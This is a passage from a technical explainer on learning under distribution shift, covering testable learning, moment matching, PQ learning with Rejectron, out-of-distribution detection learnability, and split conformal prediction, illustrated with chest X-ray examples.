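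If no rule in the class fits both distributions perfectly, the guarantee on the target error becomes a multiple of λ plus ε. This is why the model does not contradict the impossibility theorems. In the first theorem, λ is small but the discrepancy is large, so the learner can now reject. In the second, with the odd and even points, the learner detects no problem and accepts. But λ is close to 1 in the world where its classifier fails, so the guarantee places no useful limit on the target error there.

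An ordinary learner can lower its failure probability by running several times and keeping the classifier that does best on fresh labelled data. A learner in this model has no target labels, so it cannot compare its classifiers on T. Klivans and colleagues instead have it take a majority vote among the runs that accept, which makes the bound on the error four times as large.

### Counting the uncertain inputs

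Threshold classifiers show how such a learner can work. The source samples narrow the possible cut-offs to a gap. Every threshold that fits the source data, including the true one, assigns the same labels outside this gap, so the learner can err only inside it. The learner therefore counts how many target scores fall in the gap. If 30 out of 10,000 do, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the true share of such scores, and hence the target error, at about 1.7%. If 3,000 do, the learner rejects.

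Klivans and colleagues call the corresponding set of inputs the *disagreement region* and use it for *halfspaces*, which are linear classifiers that assign label 1 on one side of a flat boundary. Their source inputs have d features and follow a standard Gaussian distribution, meaning that the features are independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the boundary passes through the origin, only its direction is unknown, and the algorithm has three steps:

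1. Fit a direction to the labelled source data, using enough samples that the true direction lies within a distance of ε^(3/2)/(10√d) from it.
2. For each target input, check whether all directions within that distance assign the same label. If they do not, count the input as uncertain.
3. Reject if more than ¾ε of the target inputs are uncertain. Otherwise, return the fitted classifier.

The algorithm is sound because the true direction is among those it checks, so the fitted classifier can be wrong only on uncertain inputs. It is complete because uncertain inputs lie in a thin slab around the boundary, and this slab has little probability under a Gaussian distribution. With 100 features and ε = 5%, the slab contains about 0.09% of the source inputs, far below the rejection limit of 3.75%. To guarantee a target error of 5%, the learner must reach a source error of about 0.004%, but its running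 time is still polynomial in d and 1/ε.

The algorithm accepts many target distributions that are very different from S. For example, it accepts a target whose inputs all lie far from the boundary on one side, because none of them is uncertain.

For some classes, the method works for any source distribution. One example is the class of *parity* rules, which assign label 1 when an odd number of certain features are present. The learner does not know which features count. If a new input is a combination of earlier ones, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, its label is the same combination of their labels. Otherwise, its label is uncertain. With d features, at most d inputs in any sequence are not combinations of earlier ones, so after m source samples the next one is uncertain with probability at most d/(m + 1). For 100 features and 10,000 samples, that is about 1%. Klivans and colleagues also obtain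 a polynomial-time learner for parities under any distribution, using a more general argument.

The method fails for halfspaces whose boundary can lie anywhere. Suppose the rule assigns label 1 only to inputs that lie more than √d from the origin in one unknown direction. With d = 100 features, this is ten standard deviations out, so a source sample will practically never contain such an input. All source labels are then 0, and the direction remains unknown. About half of all source inputs have a length greater than √d, and each of them would have label 1 for some choice of direction. The learner would therefore count about half of its inputs as uncertain and reject even without a shift. The number of source samples needed to avoid this is exponential in d.

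Stavropoulos explains a simple version of the remedy. When nearly all source labels agree, the learner returns the constant classifier with the common label. That classifier is wrong only beyond the boundary, and the learner can bound the share of such target inputs without knowing where they are. Let w be the unknown direction, a vector of length 1, and τ the distance of the boundary from the origin. Markov's inequality gives

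P_T( w·x > τ ) ≤ average over T of (w·x)² / τ².

The average of (w·x)² in any direction w depends only on the averages of products of two features. The learner computes these averages on the target inputs and rejects unless they are close to their Gaussian values. If they are close, the average of (w·x)² is close to 1 in every direction, so a boundary at a distance of 1/√ε or more cuts off at most about ε of the target inputs. For ε = 5%, this bound applies to all boundaries beyond 4.5 standard deviations. With 100 features, the learner must compute 5,050 averages.

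Nearer boundaries leave some cases with the rare label in the source data, and from these the learner can recover the direction. At 4.5 standard deviations, however, only about four source inputs in a million have the rare label. Products of four features give the sharper bound 3/τ⁴, so the learner can already use the constant classifier from 2.8 standard deviations, where about one source input in 370 has the rare label. In exchange it has to check 4.6 million averages. Klivans and colleagues use products of about log(1/ε) features, which gives a running time of d^O(log 1/ε). (O hides constant factors, and Õ, used below, also hides logarithms.)

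### Comparing moments

The average of a product of features is a *moment*, and the number of factors is its *degree*. Klivans and colleagues also turned the comparison of moments into a general method:

1. Compute all target moments of degree up to 2k. Reject if any of them differs from its source value by more than a small tolerance.
2. Otherwise, write the labels as −1 and 1 and fit a polynomial p of degree k to the labelled source data by least squares.
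3. Return the classifier that assigns the label 1 where p is positive and −1 elsewhere.

The squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree 2k, so its average depends only on the moments in step 1. If these moments match on S and T, two polynomials that are close on S are also close on T. But the true rule f is not a polynomial, and a polynomial that approximates it well on S may be far off on inputs that are rare in S and common in T.

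The proof closes this gap with two polynomials of degree k, one never above f and one never below it, whose average squared difference on S is small. That difference stays small on T when the moments match, and f always lies between the two polynomials, so f is close to the lower polynomial on T as well. The fitted polynomial p is close to the lower polynomial on S because both are close to f there, and the matching moments keep them close on T. Hence p is close to f on T. Wherever p has the wrong sign, it differs from f by at least 1, so the target error is at most the average squared difference between p and f on T. The argument needs squares because the absolute difference between two polynomials is not a polynomial.

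The method therefore works for any class that low-degree polynomials can sandwich. The simplest case is *decision trees*, which reach a label through a series of yes-or-no questions. The upper polynomial is the tree cut off after k questions, with every unfinished branch labeled 1. The lower polynomial is the same except that those branches are labeled −1. If a tree with 100 nodes is cut off after 15 questions, a uniformly random input reaches an unfinished branch with probability at most 100/2¹⁵, or about 0.3%.

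T can pass the test and still be far from S. Suppose each target feature independently takes the values −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. All moments up to degree 5 match those of a standard Gaussian, but the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1. A test with k = 2 accepts this target distribution, which is the correct result for any rule that quadratic polynomials sandwich closely enough.

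These are the main running times that Klivans and colleagues obtain. An intersection of halfspaces assigns label 1 only to inputs that satisfy several linear conditions at once.

| Class of rules | Source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Gaussian | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces, λ = 0 | Gaussian | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces, any λ | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
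| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces, any λ | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s, any λ | uniform bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

The table shows how the number of samples grows, but that number can be enormous even with a moderate number of features. In the general moment method, the tolerance in step 1 is ε/(100·B²·d^(4k)), where B bounds the coefficients of the polynomials. With 100 features, ε = 5% and the smallest possible choice k = B = 1, the moments have to agree to within 5 × 10⁻¹². Estimating the average of a yes-or-no feature that precisely takes more than 10²² samples, compared with 10¹⁵ for testing uniformity directly. The moment method needs fewer samples only when there are more features. With 1,000 features, the same calculation gives about 10³⁰ samples, compared with about 10¹⁵⁰ for testing uniformity.

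### Limits for every learner of this kind

The dependence on λ is unavoidable. Suppose T has exactly the same inputs as S. The source rule also labels T in world A, where λ is 0, but every target label is reversed in world B, where λ is 1. The learner gets no target labels, so it can't distinguish the two worlds. Completeness requires it to accept in world A and return a classifier close to the source rule, so it does the same in world B, where that classifier is almost always wrong. A guarantee of the form cλ + ε is therefore possible only if c is about 1 or more. Klivans and colleagues concede that this construction is contrived, but the same argument applies to milder versions. If 2% of the target labels are reversed, λ is 2% and the error is also roughly 2%.

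The known algorithms have a larger c. The general moment method guarantees a target error of at most 32λ + ε, which is 64% plus ε when λ is 2%. A learner with unlimited computing time could estimate the discrepancy directly and achieve 2λ + ε, or λ + ε if some classifier in the class fits the source perfectly. Since λ is unknown, acceptance alone does not give the user a numerical bound on the target error.

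For some classes, such as monotone rules, no efficient test exists even when λ = 0. A rule is *monotone* if changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never changes the label from 1 to 0. For example, an additional symptom never removes a diagnosis. Without shift, known algorithms can learn monotone rules from uniform inputs in roughly 2^√d time for a fixed error. Klivans and colleagues proved that a learner that must be sound and complete under shift needs at least 2^(0.04d) source samples or at least that many target samples, for ε and δ up to 0.1 and all sufficiently large d.

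The proof combines collisions with a rule that cannot be inferred from the source data. Z is a collection of M = 2^(0.1d) inputs drawn at random. The source distribution is uniform over all inputs in both worlds.

In world A, T is also uniform and every input has label 0. The learner must accept, and its classifier must output 0 on at least 90% of the target inputs.

In world B, T is uniform over Z. An input has label 1 if it has all the "yes" features of some member of Z, and label 0 otherwise. This rule is monotone and gives label 1 to every target input. The learner must either reject or return a classifier that outputs 1 on at least 90% of Z.

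To tell the worlds apart, the learner can look for a repeated target input or for a source input with label 1. Target inputs from Z look like uniform ones until a member of Z appears twice, and with N samples such repeats change the distribution of the observations by at most N²/M. A random source input has all the "yes" features of a given member of Z with probability (3/4)^d, because each feature rules this out with probability 1/4. Since Z has M members, the probability that any of the N source inputs has label 1 is at most MN(3/4)^d.

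With 1,000 features and N = 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion samples of each sort), the first quantity is about one in a million and the second about 10⁻⁸³. The learner therefore behaves almost identically in both worlds and violates one of its two guarantees. It cannot detect that T puts all its weight on a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. In world B, an ordinary learner gets no examples labeled 1, so it predicts 0 everywhere and is almost always right on S.

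The same argument works for convex sets with Gaussian inputs. In high dimensions, nearly all inputs have a length close to √d. In world A, the rule assigns label 1 to a ball around the origin with radius slightly below √d, which contains less than 1% of the inputs. In world B, the convex set also includes M random inputs outside the ball, each of which adds a narrow spike. Random inputs are far apart, so source inputs practically never land in a spike. T consists of the tips of the spikes. The lower bound is again 2^(0.04d), and ordinary learning again takes roughly 2^√d.

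### Conditions that the source data never show

Halfspaces far from the source data also limit how fast the algorithms in the table can be made. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, proved this for *statistical-query* algorithms. Such an algorithm requests the average of some function over T and receives an answer correct to within a tolerance φ, without access to individual target inputs. Estimating an average to within φ takes about 1/φ² samples, so a tiny tolerance corresponds to a large sample. Gradient descent and the comparison of moments both fit this model.

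Their theorem shows that a learner for a single halfspace, with no restriction on its position, needs either a huge number of queries or a tolerance that shrinks almost as fast as d^(−log(1/ε)). This lower bound nearly matches the algorithm's running time of d^O(log 1/ε). In the proof, every source label is 0, so the true boundary may lie far out in any direction. If T is Gaussian, the learner has to accept and answer 0 almost everywhere. If T puts somewhat more than ε of its probability beyond the boundary, the learner has to reject or answer 1 there.

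A learner that meets both demands can therefore detect a hidden direction in which T is not Gaussian. Klivans and colleagues choose T so that its low-degree moments in that direction match a Gaussian's. There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and a single query can provide information about only a few of them.

The theorem is for a target error of ε = 1/d⁴, or one error in 100 million when there are d = 100 features. It does not rule out a fast algorithm for a target error of 5%, and for any fixed ε the existing algorithm already runs in time polynomial in d.

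The hard case does not arise for a single halfspace if the source is *balanced*, meaning that each label covers at least a share ε of the source inputs. For intersections of two halfspaces, balance does not rule it out. One halfspace may split the source in half while the other excludes only distant inputs in an unknown direction. The source labels then give no information about the second halfspace, and an ordinary learner can ignore it without losing accuracy. But T may contain many of the inputs that the second halfspace excludes. Like the infants, these inputs are missing from the source, but they are hard to recognise even in the unlabelled target data.

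When all boundaries pass through the origin and the source is balanced, an algorithm by Klivans and colleagues reduces the time for k halfspaces from d^poly(k/ε) to poly(d)·2^poly(k/ε), where poly stands for some polynomial. The learner first uses the source labels to find a small set of directions on which the rule depends. It lists candidate rules on a fine grid of these directions and keeps the ones with low source error. It then checks on the target inputs that moving a boundary to the nearest grid point changes few labels, which ensures that at least one candidate is close to the true rule on T. Finally, the learner rejects if any two candidates disagree on more than ε/2 of the target inputs. Otherwise, every candidate is close to the one that is nearly right, so the learner can return any of them. Comparing only the listed candidates avoids the NP-hard problem of computing the discrepancy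 over the whole class.

### Accepting harmless shifts

The proof of the 2006 bound uses only the disagreements between the returned classifier and the best one, so a learner does not need the discrepancy over all pairs of classifiers. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gave the first efficient tests for a discrepancy measured relative to one fixed classifier. Its learners finish training before testing begins, and the test runs in polynomial time. The paper also gave the first positive results for convex sets that depend on only a few dimensions, where the lower bound of 2^(0.04d) does not apply.

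They call some of their learners *universal* because these must accept a family of target distributions, whereas basic completeness only requires accepting S itself. Stavropoulos gives an example for halfspaces with two conditions on T. In every direction, the fourth moment must stay below a constant, and the share of inputs within a distance r of the origin must be at most proportional to r. The first condition limits how many inputs lie far from the origin, and the second limits how many lie close to a possible boundary. The learner uses one standard matrix calculation to check that the variance is bounded in every direction, instead of comparing each moment with its Gaussian value.

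A *tolerant* learner must accept whenever the total variation distance between S and T is at most some ε. A learner that satisfies only basic completeness may reject because the share of patients over 70 has risen from 20% to 20.1%, although such a shift can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the error if the labelling rule stays the same. Goel (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, observes that earlier algorithms either depended on computationally hard subproblems or could abstain entirely after a tiny shift.

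Stavropoulos outlines how such a learner removes outliers. As long as the target inputs have a variance above 10 in some direction, the learner looks for a cut-off in that direction beyond which T has at least twice as much probability as the Gaussian source. It discards the target inputs beyond the cut-off and repeats. At the end, it rejects if it has discarded more than a small multiple of ε.

This limit does not make the learner reject small shifts. At least half of the probability it discards is an excess of T over S, and the total excess cannot exceed the total variation distance between them. If that distance is at most ε, the learner discards at most about 2ε. The infants make up 20% of the films in use, so a learner with a tolerance of 5% may still reject them, as it should.

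Most of these algorithms assume that the source inputs are Gaussian or uniform bits, and X-ray films are neither. Klivans and colleagues note that, for halfspaces through the origin, the learner could also test the source inputs and reject if they are not close enough to Gaussian. The learner would then remain sound without the assumption, but completeness would not guarantee acceptance for a hospital whose data fail that test, even if S and T were identical.

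A learner can achieve completeness for every source distribution on thresholds and parities. More generally, Klivans and colleagues show that such completeness follows from PQ learning, a model in which the learner may abstain on individual inputs. But the known general algorithms for PQ learning require solving other learning problems that have no known fast method, even for simple classes.

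## Can a system recognise the individual inputs it should not answer?

A learner that rejects the whole target sample because a fifth of the films show infants also withholds its answers for the adults, 95% of which are right. It would lose less by abstaining on single films. A *selective classifier* does this. It comes with a set of accepted inputs, labels those, and abstains on the rest. (A prediction set, which lists several possible labels, is a partial form of abstention.)

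Before 2020, no guarantee for selective classifiers covered arbitrary S and T, even for a class as simple as intervals on a line. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, supplied one and called the model *PQ learning*, after their letters for the source (P) and the target (Q). The learner receives n labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs. A single rule from a known class of VC dimension d labels both distributions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must keep two numbers small:

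- the *target error*, the probability that it accepts a target input and mislabels it;
- the *source rejection rate*, the probability that it rejects a fresh source input.

### Why nobody can promise few target rejections

A user would rather have a limit on the share of target inputs rejected. But if T consists only of infants and the source data leave their labels open, a learner that wants to avoid errors must reject every film. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore bound target rejections only relative to the size of the shift:

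target rejection rate ≤ source rejection rate + TV(S, T).

This holds because a target input can be generated by drawing a source input and, with probability TV(S, T), replacing it. The learner can reject the result only if it rejects the original or the original was replaced. In the infant example, TV is 0.20, so a learner that rejects 1% of source films rejects at most 21% of target films. Rejected films that are at most three times as likely under T as under S make up at most 3% of all target films.

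The learner may therefore answer for nearly all the adults and none of the infants. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such uneven rejection can itself cause harm, and would sometimes prefer a more varied training sample to a classifier that abstains.

The target error is a share of all target inputs, including those the learner rejects. If the learner rejects 90% of them and its target error is 5%, half of its answers may be wrong. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) uses the standard measures for selective classifiers, the error rate among accepted inputs and the share of inputs accepted. A user can bound that error rate by dividing the guaranteed target error by the share accepted, which can be measured without labels.

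### Rejecting where consistent rules disagree

The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, *Rejectron*, starts by accepting every input and then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no mistakes on the labelled source sample.
2. Among the rules in the class that agree with h on every source example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most accepted target inputs.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the target sample, reject all inputs on which they disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

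The true rule agrees with h on every source example, so it is always among the candidates in step 2. When the search stops, it therefore disagrees with h on at most a fraction ε of the accepted target sample, and those disagreements are h's errors. The algorithm never rejects an example in its source sample. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The rejected region is thus defined by few rules from a small class and contains none of the n source examples, so it is likely to have low probability under S.

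If some rule in the class matches h on all the adults but labels the infants ill, Rejectron rejects the infants. If no rule in the class does this, the adults' labels determine the infants' labels, and Rejectron accepts the infants. That decision is reliable only if the true rule belongs to the class.

The guarantee limits the target error to 2ε* and the source rejection rate to ε*, where

ε* = √( 8d·ln(2n) / n ) + 8·ln(16/δ) / n.

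For d = 10, δ = 5% and a million samples of each sort, the bounds are 6.8% for errors and 3.4% for rejections. With 10,000 of each, they are 57% and 29%, which are too high to be useful. The learner can trade errors against rejections, and halving the permitted error roughly doubles the bound on rejections.

Without a shift, a learner's error in this setting falls roughly as d/n. With a shift, the sum of errors and rejections falls only as √(d/n), and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no learner can reduce this sum faster, even with unlimited unlabelled target inputs.

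A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose one very common source input has label 0. A hundred other inputs each have a source probability of 1 in 10,000, and the target is uniform over them. Exactly one of the hundred has label 1, and the learner doesn't know which. A source sample of 10,000 misses about 37 of the hundred, and with probability 37% the input with label 1 is among them. When that happens, the learner can either reject the unseen inputs, which make up 0.37% of the source, or answer 0 on all of them and get 1% of the target wrong. Rejecting gives the smaller loss, which averages 0.14% over all samples. With a million source examples and a thousand rare inputs, the same calculation gives about 0.014%, so a hundred times as much data reduces the loss only tenfold.

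Noise weakens what a learner can guarantee. If we can assume only that some rule in the class has an error of at most η on both the training and test distributions, no learner can guarantee that its error and rejection rates both stay below √(η/8). For η = 2%, that limit is 5%. Rejectron comes close to this limit.

### The need for unlabelled target inputs

Rejectron chooses which inputs to reject only after it has seen the target inputs, whereas a selective classifier trained on source data alone has to choose beforehand. An adversary who finds one input that such a classifier accepts and misclassifies can then submit it repeatedly.

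Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters. They trained on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters and built two test sets, each half ordinary letters. The rest of the first set was capitals. For the rest of the second, an adversary took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, each with a single pixel slightly altered. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from source data when to abstain, had an error of 0.81% on the set with capitals, where it rejected 46% of the images, but 76.78% with the altered copies. The second figure is too high for the whole set, half of which was ordinary letters, so it presumably covers only the copies. A much simpler method trained a second classifier to tell source from target inputs and rejected whatever looked clearly like target. This can detect the copies because they are recognisable as a group, although each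 one looks normal. At a suitable threshold, the method kept both errors and rejections of source inputs low on both sets.

This defence needs a batch of target inputs before the system answers, or a willingness to withdraw answers later.

### The cost in computation

Step 2 of Rejectron is an ordinary training problem. The algorithm builds an artificial data set with n + 1 copies of every source example, labelled as h labels it, and one copy of every accepted target input, given the opposite of h's label. It then looks for the rule with the fewest errors on this data set. There may be no rule that fits the data well, and finding the best one is then *agnostic learning*, which means learning with arbitrary label noise. No fast algorithm for agnostic learning is known for many simple classes of rules.

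Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, determined how much of this difficulty is necessary by showing that PQ learning is equivalent, up to polynomial factors, to *reliable learning*. A reliable learner for label 1 receives examples with arbitrary labels. It must return a rule that almost never assigns 1 to an example labelled 0, and that misses only slightly more 1s than the best rule in the class that never makes this mistake. A reliable learner for label 0 does the same with the labels swapped.

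Their algorithm, *Slice-and-Dice*, trains a classifier h and then handles the inputs that h labels 0 separately from those it labels 1. For the inputs that h labels 0, it mixes source examples, which keep their true labels, with target inputs, which are all labelled 1. It passes the mixture to the reliable learner and rejects the inputs to which the resulting rule assigns 1. This step rejects few source inputs, because the rule almost never assigns 1 to a source example with label 0. The true rule never makes that error, and it assigns 1 to every target input that h wrongly labels 0. So as long as many such inputs remain, the reliable learner must return a rule that assigns 1 to a region of some size, and the algorithm repeats the step.

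The slicing is necessary. Suppose the class consists of lines through the origin, the source contains only a point u and its mirror image −u, and the target also contains v and −v. The label of u does not determine the labels of v and −v. No line through the origin has u and −u on one side and v and −v on the other. Each slice contains only one point from each pair, and a line through the origin can separate those two points.

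For the converse, one can take any labelled data and run a PQ learner with the label-0 examples as the source and the label-1 inputs as the unlabelled target. The resulting rule assigns 1 wherever the learner rejects or answers 1. The rule has few false positives because the learner rejects few source inputs, and the learner's low error on the target limits the false negatives.

The equivalence places PQ learning between learning without noise and agnostic learning. Parities are PQ-learnable, because the learner can reject every input that is not a combination of earlier ones. Cryptographers, however, rely on parities being hard to learn from noisy labels. A *conjunction* assigns label 1 when all the features in some list are present. Conjunctions are easy to learn without shift, but a PQ learner for them would also give a way to learn rules that assign label 1 when any one of several such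 lists is complete, which has been an open problem since 1984. So even very simple rules may have no efficient PQ learner that works for every S and T.

Later algorithms do not need a general-purpose noisy learner. For classes such as halfspaces, Goel gave the first complete algorithms whose running time stays manageable as the number of features grows. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) fits a classifier to the source by polynomial regression, then uses unlabelled inputs from S and T to filter out regions where the classifier's low error may not carry over to T. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of decisions, where a system that imitates an expert may stop partway.

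### Detecting unfamiliar inputs without seeing any

Many deployed systems have to judge each input as it arrives, with no target sample to study first. Research on *out-of-distribution detection* addresses this case. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines the source as containing K classes and the target as a mixture of source inputs and unfamiliar inputs that belong to none of those classes. The unfamiliar share, α, can be anything from 0 to just under 1. The learner sees only labelled source examples and must return a classifier that puts familiar inputs in the right class and unfamiliar ones in an extra class, K + 1.

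Detection is *learnable* for a family of such mixtures if a single algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best classifier in the hypothesis class as the sample grows, at one rate for the whole family. In ordinary learning theory, a finite VC dimension makes this possible for all distributions at once, but Fang and colleagues proved that it is impossible for out-of-distribution detection.

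Suppose a detector reads one score and flags inputs above a cut-off as unfamiliar. Familiar scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and unfamiliar scores are uniform between 0.8 and 1.8, so the two overlap between 0.8 and 1. A cut-off at 1 misses 20% of the unfamiliar inputs, and a cut-off at 0.8 flags 20% of the familiar ones. The overall error depends on the unfamiliar share α:

| Unfamiliar share | Cut-off 0.8 | Cut-off 0.9 | Cut-off 1.0 | Best possible |
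|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 2% |

The source sample contains no information about α. Whatever rule the learner picks, its errors in the first and last rows add up to at least 20%, so in one of those rows its error is at least 8 percentage points higher than that of the best possible detector. This is true even if the learner knows both score distributions exactly.

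For any fixed detector, the error changes linearly with α, while the best possible error rises to 10% in the middle and falls again. Fang and colleagues used this observation to show that learning is possible only if, at every α, the best error in the class equals the weighted average of its best errors on familiar inputs alone and on unfamiliar inputs alone. Here both of those errors are zero, because the detector can accept everything or flag everything, so the condition fails at every α between 0 and 1. In their simulations with 15,000 to 25,000 examples, a standard detector's error changed linearly with α, while the best error did not.

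Part of this difficulty arises because the learner has no target inputs. In the example, four fifths of the unfamiliar scores and none of the familiar ones lie above 1, so the learner could work out α from target inputs even without labels. Those inputs would not remove the 10% error at α = 50%, and they would help less if the learner did not know what unfamiliar inputs look like.

Detection is not learnable over all distributions for any class with at least two ways to divide inputs into familiar and unfamiliar, because those distributions include overlapping mixtures. Even forbidding overlap does not guarantee learnability. Suppose half of the familiar inputs have score 0.3, half have 0.7, and all unfamiliar inputs have 0.5. No cut-off separates the familiar inputs from the unfamiliar ones, and at α = ⅓ the best cut-off is wrong a third of the time, although the condition requires zero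 error. Intervals would separate these inputs, but Fang and colleagues proved that every class of finite VC dimension fails on some arrangement if its rules can flag any given input and can accept arbitrarily many inputs.

### When detection is learnable

If there are only finitely many possible inputs and familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, a learner can accept exactly the inputs in its source sample. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the sample grows. Fang and colleagues showed that with one familiar class, detection in this case requires a hypothesis class that contains almost every possible rule. For fully connected neural networks of suitable size, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ greyscale images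 of 28 by 28 pixels, so a learner that memorises its sample would reject practically every new one.

It is more useful to assume a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of the earlier paper, consider unfamiliar inputs that all lie more than a distance τ from every familiar input, within a bounded space. If the familiar classes are learnable, a nearest-neighbour detector then succeeds given enough data. Suppose the space is divided into cells narrower than τ. A cell that contains a training example contains no unfamiliar inputs, and a large sample puts an example in nearly every cell where familiar inputs are likely to fall. But with ten features between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, there are ten billion cells, so the sample may have to be huge unless the familiar inputs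 occupy few of them.

They also give an exact criterion for finitely many possible source distributions on a bounded space. For each source, one rule in the class must be nearly optimal both on that source and on every unfamiliar distribution that may accompany it. Another positive result requires that a class of limited size contain a perfect detector and that the mixture's concentration be bounded, which excludes an adversary who repeats one image.

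*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) instead relaxes the definition by letting the amount of data needed vary with the task. Several negative results then become positive. For example, if a gap of unknown width separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, a nearest-neighbour detector whose radius shrinks slowly as data accumulate will eventually have a radius smaller than the gap. The user cannot tell when this has happened, so the result is little help to someone who must vouch for the detector today.

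### Detectors based on generative models

A *deep generative model* is a neural network that learns the probability distribution of its training data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) recounts that, for several kinds of these models, flagging inputs with low probability under the model failed to separate unfamiliar inputs from those like the training data. Models trained on everyday photographs assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to photographs.

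The 2019 paper attributes this to high-dimensional geometry. When points have 1,000 independent standard normal features, the density is highest at the origin, yet nearly all points lie about 32 units away. The paper therefore proposes flagging inputs whose density is unusually high or low, which worked in many of the difficult cases.

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved that no method can guarantee better than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar distributions matter. Detectors are usually measured by *AUC*, the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. For example, a source may produce two familiar inputs, a and b, with equal probability. If a detector scores b above a, its AUC is 0.75 when all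 unfamiliar inputs equal a, and 0.25 when they all equal b. The two values add up to 1 for every detector, so at least one of them is always 0.5 or less, which is no better than chance.

They then argue that the models' estimates are at fault. House numbers are not the kind of photographs the models were trained on, so the true distribution should give them almost no probability. A very small estimation error is enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose there are 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely photographs and 10⁵⁰ possible house-number pictures, and the model spreads 0.1% of its probability evenly over the house-number pictures. The model is within a total variation distance of 0.001 of the truth, and only one in a thousand of its samples is a house number. Yet it gives each house-number picture about 10⁴⁷ times the probability of a photograph.

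*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) had suggested that a failed probability test need not mean a badly calibrated model. The two views differ less than they seem to, since the model in this example is almost perfectly calibrated overall but wrong by 47 orders of magnitude where it matters. The 2019 paper gives Zhang and colleagues some support, because its detector's performance on the same pair of data sets varied drastically between models, which would be odd if the data alone were the cause.

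### What a benchmark score establishes

Benchmarks for these detectors pair a familiar data set with an unfamiliar one. Some pairs are far apart, such as photographs (CIFAR-10) and handwritten digits (MNIST). Others are close, such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects. With enough test images, a high AUC establishes that the detector ranks this familiar set above this unfamiliar set. The positive theorems for well-separated inputs make success on distant pairs unsurprising. For close pairs, where the two groups may overlap, Fang and colleagues say it is an open question whether detection is feasible, and they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. SelectiveNet's results on capitals and on altered copies show that a score on one target can be a poor guide to performance on another.

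The AUC also does not reflect how common unfamiliar inputs are. If a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, 95% of its alarms are correct when half of all inputs are unfamiliar, but only 16% are correct when one input in a hundred is unfamiliar.

The score also does not measure the errors of the classifier behind the detector. A film that resembles the training data can still be hard to read, and the classifier may get it wrong without any alarm. A detector trained on photographs of cats may flag every painting of a cat, including those the classifier would label correctly. Measuring how often the accepted answers are wrong requires counting the errors among them, which takes labels from the target.

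## Can prediction sets stay reliable for every input, class and shift?

An uncertain system can return a prediction set instead of abstaining. The set's *coverage* is the probability that it contains the true label. Listing every label gives full coverage but no information, so a useful method has to reach the promised coverage with small sets. For a numerical outcome, such as a patient's blood pressure, the set is an interval, and a shorter interval is more useful.

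### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns the output of any trained model into prediction sets. Its simplest version is *split conformal prediction*. Suppose a model estimates the probabilities of three labels for each chest film: healthy, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. For a coverage of 90%, the procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside some labelled films that play no part in training, called the *calibration sample*. In this example there are 19.
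2. Give each of them a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label. A high score means that the model did badly on that film.
3. Sort the scores and take the 18th smallest as the threshold. With n films, the rule is to take number 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new film, compute the score of each possible label and include those at or below the threshold.

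If the 18th score is 0.80, the set includes every label with an estimated probability of at least 20%. A film with estimates of 70% bacterial, 25% viral and 5% healthy therefore gets the set "bacterial or viral".

The proof assumes only that the 19 calibration films and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The true label's score on the new film is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th. The set contains the true label exactly when that rank is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20 if there are no ties. This argument holds for any distribution and any model. A poor model has high scores and therefore large sets, but the coverage is the same. With only eight calibration films, the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so the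 threshold is infinite and every set contains all labels.

The 90% is an average over calibration samples as well as over new films. About one in twelve calibration samples of 19 films gives a threshold that covers fewer than 80% of new films. A stricter guarantee, called *probably approximately correct* (PAC), requires coverage of at least 90% for, say, 95% of calibration samples. Meeting it with a finite threshold takes at least 29 calibration films.

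### Coverage at every input

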